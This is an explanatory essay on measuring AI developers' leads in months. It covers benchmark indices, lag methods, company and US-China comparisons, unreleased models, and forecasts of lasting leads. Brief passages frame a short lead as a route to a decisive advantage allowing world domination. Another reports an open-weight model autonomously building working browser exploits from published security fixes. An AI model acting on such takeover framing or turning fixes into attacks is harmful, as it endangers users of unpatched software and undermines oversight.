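# How Many Months the Leading AI Developer Is Ahead of Its Nearest Rival

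## What it means to be some months ahead

People usually compare AI developers in units of time, saying that one company is three months ahead of its rival, or that Chinese models are half a year behind American ones. Such a claim describes how long a follower takes to match aVlevel of capability that the frontier has already reached. The frontier is the best capability that any AI model has reached by a given date. Nearly all published figures use the public frontier, which counts only released models, though companies hold stronger models than they release.

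*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) says the gap between countries matters because it "changes who controls the future". A more specific worry is that an intelligence explosion could turn a short lead into a decisive strategic advantage. An intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress that results when AI systems do the work of improving AI. In the version described in Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, progress comes from better algorithms and data alone, so it does not have to wait for new chips. A decisive strategic advantage is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a technological or other superiority large enough to allow complete world domination. If a short lead could become such an advantage, it would matter a good deal whether the lead was two months or ten.

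### Lag, lead and capability gap

The usual figure is a backward-looking lag, the time since the leader first reached the follower's current level. This is also the leader's lead. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, so it is a forecast. The capability gap is the difference between two models' scores on the same day, measured in points rather than months.

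OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which passed several of the same score thresholds, 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. *How far behind are open models?* uses this pair to show that the time a completed catch-up took can answer two different questions. It is how far behind DeepSeek had been as of January, and also how long followers would need to match o1-preview as of September, though nobody could have known that in September.

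While a gap is still open, the two lags can differ. Suppose the leader gains 1.5 points a month, the follower gains 1, and the gap today is 6 points. The leader was at the follower's current level four months ago (6 ÷ 1.5), but the follower needs six months to reach the leader's current level (6 ÷ 1). The two lags are equal only if both developers improve at the same rate.

Backward-looking and forward-looking estimates of a lead can differ widely, as they do for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. Looking backward, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* puts the model 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Looking forward, the essay projects how long it would take to match Claude Mythos Preview, which the US company Anthropic launched in April for a restricted programme. Moonshot would match it about 8.6 months after its launch, while Chinese developers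 taken together, whose common trend is slower, would need 11 months. The forward figures are larger partly because Mythos Preview was a big jump and partly because in the essay's trend lines Moonshot improves more slowly than Anthropic.

### One scale for many benchmarks

All of these measures need scores from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks that many models attempt. A single benchmark is useful only for a while. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2, which would both score zero on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better. Similarly, two strong models would both get nearly everything right on an easy test.

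Their remedy was to stitch dozens of benchmarks together, and the research group Epoch AI applies it in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets one number, its capability $C$. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates them like this:

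$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should therefore go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

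Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using only the models' benchmark scores, not their release dates or computing power. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be placed on the same scale because other models were tested on both benchmarks.

The equation depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding ten to every $C$ and every $D$ would change no prediction. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. A score of 157 is meaningful only relative to other scores, and in theory a ten-point step is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, a five-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model could complete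 with a 50% success rate.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single score leaves out some information about a model's abilities. In their data, Claude models did better than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. A lag on the ECI is therefore a lag in general capability, and a developer that trails overall may be level with the leader in programming and far behind in other areas.

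The scores also change when Epoch AI refits its index to newer results. In the data behind a comparison that Epoch AI published in May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 7.8 points above Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. In the data that Epoch AI used in September, the gap was 10.7 points, although neither model had changed. That 2.9-point increase, due only to the refitting, equals more than two months of frontier progress.

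### From points to months

There are two ways to convert a gap in scores into time. One is to find the earliest model that scored at least as high as the follower and count the days since its release. The other is to divide the gap by the rate at which the frontier is improving, in points per month. An estimate from early 2026 put that rate at about 15 ECI points a year, or 1.25 a month.

Kimi K3 can illustrate both calculations. It scores 157.3 in the September data. The first model to reach that level was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March 2026, 133 days before Kimi K3 was announced, so Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind on that day. The best model already released, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5. Dividing the 5.2-point gap by 1.25 points per month gives 4.1 months.

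The agreement is reassuring, but each method has a weakness. Scores rise in jumps as new models are released, so an earlier model rarely has exactly the follower's score. GPT-5.4 Pro was somewhat better than Kimi K3, so counting from its release understates the lag. Counting from the next model down, GPT-5.3 Codex, gives 5.3 months and overstates it. The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as a match. When Epoch AI compared open-weight with closed models, it counted a match if the follower might plausibly be as good, given the uncertainty in the scores, and noted that a stricter rule would have raised its average from four months to six.

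Dividing the gap by the rate of progress avoids the jumps but requires a steady trend. Epoch AI now puts the slope at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). The slope for models without that ability was 6 points a year. At that slower rate, Kimi K3's 5.2 points would have meant about ten months. The same gap in points therefore means a shorter lag when progress is faster.

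The choice of index matters even more than the choice of method. The Intelligence Index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, gives heavy weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. On that index, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* puts the same model, Kimi K3, only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind in the same week.

### A worked example from December 2026

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026) applies the first-match method to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, unlike closed models, which people can use only through the maker's service. It takes its scores from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an estimate of general capability from item response theory, the same family of statistics as the ECI. The index's points are not ECI points,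 so the figure of 1.25 a month does not apply to them.

For each open-weight model, Raschka counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score. On 3 December, the best closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points. The leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Amazon's Ergo led among American open-weight models.

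| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Amazon Ergo |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 337 | 323 |
| Weights public | 4 November | 1 December |
| First closed model at that level | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5 |
| Lag at release | 64 days | 175 days |
| Lag on 3 December | 93 days | 177 days |
| Capability gap on 3 December | 31 points | 45 points |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Fable 5.1, was 64 days behind at its release and 93 days behind 29 days later. Neither model's performance had changed, and the gap grew only because time had passed. Ergo's gap had likewise grown by two days in the two days since its release.

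*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the lag at release as $D - T$, where $D$ is the follower's release date and $T$ is the earliest date on which a closed model reached the same score. The lag on any later day is that day's date minus $T$. As long as the follower's best score stays the same, so does $T$, and the lag grows by one day per day. When the follower releases a better model, $T$ moves to a more recent date and the lag drops, so a chart of the lag over time has a sawtooth shape.

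A follower's lag on release day is different from its average lag. If a follower releases a model every four months and is always two months behind on release day, its lag grows from two months to nearly six before each new release, and averages four. Reports of a two-month lag and a four-month lag may therefore describe the same history.

The leader's newest score does not enter the calculation of a backward-looking lag. Had Claude Fable 5.2 scored 400 instead of 368, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have been 93 days behind, but the capability gap would have grown from 31 points to 63. A leap by the leader affects the lag only later, through the time the follower takes to match it, so anyone who wants to know how far apart two models are today also needs the gap in points.

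The ratio of points to days also varies. Closed models took 84 days to climb the 14 points from Ergo's level to Kimi K3.1 Pro's, then gained roughly another 31 points in the next 93 days. The second gain is approximate because each new model overshoots the level it is the first to reach. Using a single slope for the whole period would misstate at least one of the two lags.

Raschka's figures also allow a rough check on the July forecast for Moonshot. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Claude Fable 5, which the essay had put about level with Mythos Preview. By this measure, Moonshot caught up with Mythos Preview a little under seven months after that model's launch, sooner than the essay's central estimate of 8.6 months and outside its 90% range, which began at 7.05. The essay was forecasting ECI scores, and a different index might have shown Moonshot catching up later. Still, forecasts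 should be expected to make errors like this, since a single strong release can exceed the trend.

### Ahead of whom

The phrase "months ahead" is used to compare one company with another, the United States with China, and closed models with open-weight ones. The method is the same in each case. *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, for instance, applies its procedure for open-weight models to OpenAI and Anthropic as well. The comparisons differ in which models count as the leader's and which as the follower's, and that can change the answer completely.

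The comparison between China and the United States is easy to confuse with the one between open-weight and closed models because, as Epoch AI observes, nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight while the leading American models are closed. The two comparisons overlap because of what companies choose to publish. Raschka puts the best Chinese open-weight model about three months ahead of the best American open-weight model. If Chinese developers had kept their weights private this autumn, the open-weight lag on 3 December could have been as long as Ergo's 177 days, with no change in the lag between the two countries.

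Company figures are the least stable of the three. In Epoch AI's September data, Anthropic's best released model on 8 June 2026 had a score that OpenAI had first reached 95 days earlier. The next day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and took the lead by less than one point, on scores whose 90% ranges are about six points wide. A national frontier uses the best model from any of a country's companies, so the American lead over China could stay at several months while one American company overtook another within a day.

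The right figure depends on who might catch up. A company that hopes to stay alone at the front needs to know its lead over its nearest rival, which may be in the same city, rather than its lead over China. A government worried about a foreign state needs to know its country's lead over that state. Someone worried about misuse by people whom no company can cut off needs to know when the weights become public.

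## What tests of released models show

### Who has led, and for how long

OpenAI's GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, was the highest-scoring model on the ECI for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 later leaders up to June 2026, which stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 stayed the longest of these, at 98 days.

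The seven-week figure is easy to misread, because companies often overtake themselves. Grouping the leading models by company, using the release dates and scores in the same data, gives much longer spells:

| Company in the lead | From | Days | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 | GPT-4 |
| Several changes | 29 February 2024 | 112 | Claude 3 Opus, then others |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
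| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 194 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google DeepMind | 25 March 2025 | 22 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |

Between the release of o1-mini and 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, OpenAI had the best public model on 590 of 635 days. When the best model changed, it was usually one OpenAI model replacing another.

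But these leads were often very small. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 155.9, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 155.6. Epoch AI treats any increase as a change of leader, and notes that several spells would be somewhat longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

Refitting the index can also change who led and by how much. In the data that Epoch AI used in May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6, which would have put Google ahead for two weeks from 19 February. In the summer data it scored 155.1 and never led. In the September data, Anthropic was 95 days behind on the eve of Fable 5's release. In the summer data it was only 46 days behind, because Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.4 points above GPT-5.4 Pro and so counted as having matched it. Fable 5 itself scored 0.3 points below GPT-5.5 Pro in the summer data. The table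 is therefore better evidence for the general pattern than for who led, or by how much, in any particular two weeks.

The lead became more contested in the autumn. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place, and by 23 October it was tied with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the closest Google had been to the frontier since February. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, beating the previous high of 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). At the recent trend of 14 points a year, a five-point lead equals a little over four months of progress.

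The lead seems to have lasted about a week. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported on 26 November that the two companies' best public models were tied at about 174. Epoch AI's own publications support most of this. Its newsletter gives Fable 5.2 a score of 174, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, says those two models top the index.

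Other tests showed a leader rather than a tie, but they disagreed on which company it was. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, though Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found the model weak at software engineering. Whether Anthropic led, OpenAI led or neither did in late November 2026 therefore depended on the test.

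### How far behind each company has been

The second-place company can trail by a week or by half a year. The early 2026 estimate that put frontier progress at 15 ECI points a year also compared each company's best model with that trend line. A negative number means the company was ahead of the line.

| Company | Smallest lag, months | Largest lag, months |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1.6 (December 2024) | 5.7 (September 2024) |
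| Google DeepMind | −0.6 (May 2024) | 7.2 (May 2024) |
| xAI | 1.0 (July 2025) | 11.5 (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (February 2025) | 7.1 (February 2025) |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 (January 2025) | 11.9 (December 2024) |
| Alibaba | 3.3 (July 2025) | 10.0 (April 2025) |
| Mistral | 4.6 (July 2024) | 17.8 (February 2026) |
| Meta | 5.0 (July 2024) | 19.5 (February 2026) |

Anthropic's largest and smallest lags fall in the same month because it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, which cut its lag by about six months in a day. Google's largest and smallest lags also share a month. A company's lag grows between releases and drops when it releases a new model, so its largest lag partly reflects how long it waits between models.

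A single release can close most of a long lag. Meta was 19.5 months behind in February 2026. In April it released Muse Spark, which scored about the same as GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI had released 118 days earlier. The two figures come from different methods, but that would not explain a drop from 19.5 months to about four.

Anthropic never got closer than 1.2 months, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet led for 84 days in 2024. This is possible because the best available model can still fall below the trend line, which is fitted to two years of scores.

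One reader objected that the ECI probably underrates Claude. Epoch AI found that the strongest pattern in its benchmark scores was general capability, and the second was a profile typical of Claude models, which a single score mostly leaves out. Scores by subject also give the objection some support. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but in software engineering Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra 164. By these scores, Anthropic led in software engineering that month and OpenAI led in mathematics, where Astra set a record of 170.

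Since November, Epoch AI has also estimated the probability that one model is really better than another. Bogaart and colleagues put the chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1 at 99%, but the chance that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at only 72%, which is a poor basis for saying that a company leads by any number of months.

### The United States and China

Every model at the frontier of the ECI from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average in Epoch AI's analysis of that period, with gaps ranging from four months to 14. The longest gap followed the release of GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. When the data end in December 2025, no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the gap was about eight months, slightly longer than average.

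Chinese developers made up some of that ground in the spring of 2026. How much depends on the rule for a match. The first-match method requires a score at least as high as the follower's, while Epoch AI's country comparison counts from the last day on which the American leader was no more than one point better. Applying both rules to Epoch AI's summer data gives these lags for three Chinese models on their release days:

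| | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 20 April 2026 | 24 April 2026 | 19 May 2026 |
| ECI score | 151.4 | 149.7 | 153.2 |
| First US model at that level | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Lag by first match | 153 days | 260 days | 182 days |
| Lag by the one-point rule | 153 days | 157 days | 159 days |

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.3 points below GPT-5, from August 2025, and 0.8 points below GPT-5 Pro, which held the lead until 18 November. It was eight and a half months behind if those shortfalls count, and just over five months behind under the one-point rule, which ignores them. Ignoring them is reasonable because the 90% range for DeepSeek's score is about ten points wide, but it means that estimates of eight months and five months may come from the same scores.

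The choice of model to represent China also matters. A comparison based on DeepSeek, the country's best-known developer, would have missed a stronger model that Moonshot had released four days earlier.

The argument over Kimi K3 in the summer was mostly about the choice of tests. As the previous section described, the model was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI but only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved 60% of its Intelligence Index to tests with private questions or held-out answers, and the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, grew from 3 points to 12.

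Private questions matter because developers can tune their models to published ones. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks than closed models do, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. If so, most published estimates of the gap with China are somewhat too small, since most leading Chinese models are open-weight. However, the jump from 3 points to 12 can't be attributed to this effect alone, because the same revision dropped three tests, added two and made others harder, and harder tests can show differences between models that easier ones could not.

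Raschka calculated that the same model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. A gap of 12 points out of 58 sounds much larger, but the two figures do not conflict, because he used Artificial Analysis' other index and measured days rather than points.

Small differences in percentages can make a lead look smaller than it is, because a few percentage points near the top of a test's range can represent a good deal of progress. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that as little as 3 percentage points separated the top 15 models on tests of professional work such as tax and corporate finance. If a test had the same slope as WeirdML, 0.08, and the leader scored 90% and a follower 87%, the two would be 3.7 ECI points apart by the ECI's formula, or about three months at the current trend.

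### Closed and open-weight models

Epoch AI's estimates of the open-weight lag have risen with each publication, but they cover different periods and subjects, so they don't show a steadily widening gap. Its *Open-weight models* lists an average of around three months in October 2025, four months in May 2026, and six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026. The first figure is an average over January 2023 to October 2025, while the second covers only January to May 2026. The third is only for cybersecurity, for which Epoch AI built a separate index that includes many tests absent from the general one.

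The May estimate depends heavily on the method used. On average over that period, the best open-weight model scored 8 ECI points below the best closed one. At the usual rate of 1.25 points a month, that gap equals 6.4 months, but Epoch AI reported four.

The difference comes from how Epoch AI decides that an open-weight model has caught up. Epoch randomly resamples its benchmark results many times, refits the index to each resample and compares the two models. If the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples, Epoch counts it as plausibly matching the closed one. The lag is the time since the leading closed model was last one that the open-weight model plausibly matches. The stricter rule, which requires the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, gives a lag of six months, close to the 6.4 months from simple division.

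The 5% rule favors followers. The fewer benchmark results a model has, the more its score varies between resamples, and the more easily it comes out ahead in one resample out of twenty. Poorer data therefore tend to make the lag look shorter. Six months is probably the better figure for when open-weight models actually reached a given level, and four months for when closed models were last clearly out of reach.

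The October 2025 estimate has the same discrepancy. Epoch AI put the average gap at three months and also at about 7 points, but 7 points would be six months at today's trend.

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were three months behind and Chinese models seven over nearly the same years, although it describes the two gaps as closely similar. Some of the difference is real, because the best open-weight model was not always Chinese. In the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1-405B scored 128.1, while Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released the month before, scored 125.5. The rest is probably due to the different matching rules. By May 2026 the comparisons also differed because Alibaba had not released the weights of Qwen3.7-Max, which was for a time the best Chinese model.

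Two narrower results suggest the lag in particular skills can be longer than the general average. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Open-weight models also trailed closed ones by about seven months on a test of reasoning from photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

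Even so, a model half a year behind may already be able to do damage. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 analyzed security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. Without human help, it built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome. For a browser maker, the model's lag behind the best closed model matters less than whether it can turn a published fix into an attack before users receive the fix.

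### From scores to abilities

Leading the index does not guarantee success at a given job, either. In the autumn Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and Mantell and Stewart's verdict on automating that work was "not yet". Hong later tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organisation expects of employees. An employer with that standard could not yet have used a lead of five ECI points to choose a model to replace a member of staff.

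Release dates are an imperfect guide to when a company reached a given level. By release date, Google led for 22 days in the spring of 2025, until OpenAI released o3. But OpenAI had announced o3 on 20 December 2024, 117 days before releasing it, so it is much less clear that Google had the better model in early April.

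## Unreleased models, insiders' estimates and predictions of a lasting lead

### Models that companies keep to themselves

OpenAI's 117-day wait before releasing o3 is easy to see because the company had announced the model. More often, a company tests a new model and has its staff use it before outsiders know it exists. A public lead is the gap between two developers' best released models, while an internal lead is the gap between their best models, released or not. Outsiders can't measure an internal lead directly, but they can work out how a wait before release would distort a public one.

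Suppose the leader finishes a model on 1 January and the follower finishes an equally good one on 1 May, so the follower is four months behind. If the leader tests its model for two months while the follower releases immediately, the release dates are 1 March and 1 May, and the measured lag is only two months. If both wait two months, the dates are 1 March and 1 July, and the measured lag is four months again. In general:

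$$\text{measured lag} = \text{internal lag} + \text{follower's delay} - \text{leader's delay}$$

Release dates work well enough for measuring the lag between two companies that spend about the same time testing models before release, because the delays cancel out. But during a two-month delay, the leader's staff still have a better model than any the follower can buy.

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations on 7 April 2026 so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. It released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public 63 days later, which ended OpenAI's 180-day spell in the lead. If restricted models count, and if Mythos Preview was about as good as Fable 5, that spell ended after 117 days. It may have ended even earlier, because Fortune (2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic had described the model in a leaked draft as "currently far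 ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". OpenAI presumably had unreleased models too, so these dates don't establish which company was ahead internally that spring.

The size of Anthropic's lead also depended on the skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same spring, was about three months ahead of the trend, with a range of one to five. The difference suggests that Anthropic led OpenAI by something like four months at exploiting flaws, though the ranges overlap.

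The evidence of a jump was weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Organisations with access to Mythos Preview reported many more vulnerabilities that spring, but they were also spending far more on the search. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

The lead in general capability was small. *Claude Mythos #3*, by thezvi, describes Ramez Naam's calculation that Mythos moved Claude from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them, without speeding up the frontier as a whole. Ryan Greenblatt disputed whether the calculation meant much.

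An unreleased model can also change while its maker holds it back. Epoch AI found that an early version of Mythos Preview was about level with GPT-5.5 in cyber skills, but the version that partners received in April was much stronger. This makes it hard to name a single day when Anthropic gained the capability. Some of the public argument over the model came from people comparing different versions.

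Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A comparison of released models leaves it out. But it should not be counted as a full generation of hidden lead, since a model that fails such tests may be hard to use safely even inside the company.

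A company that has a good model early can use it in its other work. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote on 5 September that before its general release, the earlier GPT-6 Astra was probably OpenAI's biggest competitive advantage. Productivity had risen so much, he wrote, that the company brought some plans forward by six months (quoted in Liberty, 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*).

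That is not a six-month lead over Anthropic. Sottiaux was describing some of OpenAI's plans, he had a product to promote, and he didn't estimate how much rivals had gained from their own unreleased models. But the advantage he described is real and can recur with each new model. Three days after his post, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Its agents had used an unreleased model that the company called significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which competitors had only just got access to.

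### Estimates from interested parties

People inside the industry know things that benchmarks don't measure, but most of them also gain from a particular answer. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), put the company's best model about three to six months behind the frontier.

DeepSeek based the figure on reasoning tests, in which the model beat GPT-5.2, released in December, and fell slightly short of GPT-5.4, released in March. Those dates put the lag between seven weeks and four and a half months, so DeepSeek's range, if anything, overstated the model's lag in reasoning. The model did less well at agent work, which involves carrying out long tasks with software tools. In DeepSeek's internal tests of that work, it came only close to Claude Opus 4.5.

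DeepSeek's admission of a lag is somewhat credible because the company gains users when people believe its models nearly match American ones. Outside readers tended to think the gap was larger. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says the gap felt longer than DeepSeek's three to six months. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* treats that range as broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months, although seven is outside it, and suggests that the gap may be widening.

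By September DeepSeek was making a bolder claim. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported a score of 74.2% on a programming test, against 74.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 73.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is good evidence that DeepSeek's model was about equal to those two on that test, but it doesn't measure the overall lag, and OpenAI had by then moved on to GPT-6 Astra.

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who now runs the Chinese developer 01.AI, has given several estimates. In September 2024, NBC DFW reported his view that the leading Chinese language models were six to nine months behind and weaker ones about 15. Six months later, after DeepSeek's R1, he told Reuters that the gap had shrunk to three months in some areas (*DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to 3 months, says 01.AI founder*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025). In 2026, Bloomberg reported his estimate as six months. Lee's company benefits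 if customers and investors think the gap is small, but apart from the three months for some areas, his figures are close to Epoch AI's average of seven.

Anthropic, which has a different stake, put American models "at least several months ahead" of Chinese ones in *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May. The paper argued that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they tightened chip controls and curbed distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If they did not act, it said, Chinese developers might be only a few months behind.

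Those policies would hold back companies that compete with Anthropic for customers. Anthropic has also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of distilling Claude. The 12-to-24-month lead is what Anthropic believes its preferred policies could achieve, and the paper contains no calculation showing how fewer chips and less distillation would produce it.

Despite their opposed interests, DeepSeek, Lee and Anthropic all say the present gap is a matter of months. Their agreement makes that estimate somewhat more credible, but less so than three independent measurements would, because all three can see the same public benchmarks. They have much less evidence for their predictions about whether the gap will last.

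### Predictions that nobody could catch up

In a 2023 investor pitch deck obtained by TechCrunch, Anthropic made the stronger prediction that the companies that trained the best 2025/26 models would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Anthropic was trying to raise money, and investors who believed this prediction had a reason to invest right away.

Taken literally, the prediction can't be judged yet, because the cycles after the 2025/26 models have barely begun. But there is little sign so far that rivals can no longer catch up. OpenAI had the best public model for most of 2025, and Google and Anthropic later overtook it. Meta made up more than a year with a single release.

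Informed observers also disagreed about who was ahead. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes a near-consensus among insiders in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered, though OpenAI led on the ECI for most of that time. In *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, FutureSearch judged Anthropic, Google and OpenAI effectively tied on models early that year and predicted that Anthropic would finish the year ahead. In late November, OpenAI and Anthropic were level on the ECI.

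The 2023 claim has held up better if "anyone" meant new entrants rather than established rivals, because no newcomer has taken the lead. Second Thoughts describes only OpenAI and Anthropic as defining the course of AI. That would give a small group a lasting advantage, with no member safely ahead of the others.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction about the lead between countries in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He expected American developers to be years ahead of Chinese ones by default, because they had stopped publishing their best methods. He estimated that the American advantage in methods was worth ten to a hundred times as much computing power. That is a lead of about two to four years, because he thought better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed for a given result about threefold each year.

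He also expected the United States to lose this lead through poor security. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks. Someone could explain the key points of a new method in an hour's conversation, and a spy could steal a finished model's weights, which are a large file. Unless security improved, he predicted, American companies would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026. He cared about the size of the lead mainly because a lead of two years, unlike one of two months, would leave time to slow down and make very powerful AI safe.

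Aschenbrenner expected a lead of years if the secrets stayed safe, and rough parity if they leaked. The outcome has been in between, with Chinese models trailing by months. He also expected open-weight models to fall further behind, but they too have stayed within months of the frontier. On a narrower reading that prediction was right, since the very best models are still closed.

Aschenbrenner's warning about theft is harder to assess because successful spies try to hide the evidence. By mid-2026 there was no public evidence that China had stolen breakthroughs of the kind he described. Leakage through distillation is better documented. Anthropic says that Chinese developers have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. Vetting staff and guarding weights, two of Aschenbrenner's main remedies, do little to stop rivals from collecting outputs through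 customer accounts.

Other parts of the forecast have a mixed record. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found it more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, and noted that the United States had loosened export controls, whereas Aschenbrenner had expected a security response. Aschenbrenner also thought that China might outbuild the United States. That has not happened with chips. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's output in 2026 amounts to 4% of Nvidia's total computing power, falling to 2% in 2027. Yet in September 2026 Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap between American and Chinese models "narrow and fragile", as Chan and Castillo reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

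### Compute, copying and talent

The main reason to expect a lasting lead is that some developers have far more computing power (compute) than others. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). With more compute, a company can train larger models and run more experiments to find better algorithms.

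The essay is about whether developers with a tenth of the compute can make up the difference by being more efficient. Methods that help both sides equally leave the gap at tenfold, so to narrow it the follower needs methods that help it more than they help the leader.

Inventing better algorithms probably doesn't give the leading developers a lasting lead. Developers that are behind also have good researchers, and limited resources push them to find efficiencies, as DeepSeek has done with several inventions. But the leaders can test more ideas and pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

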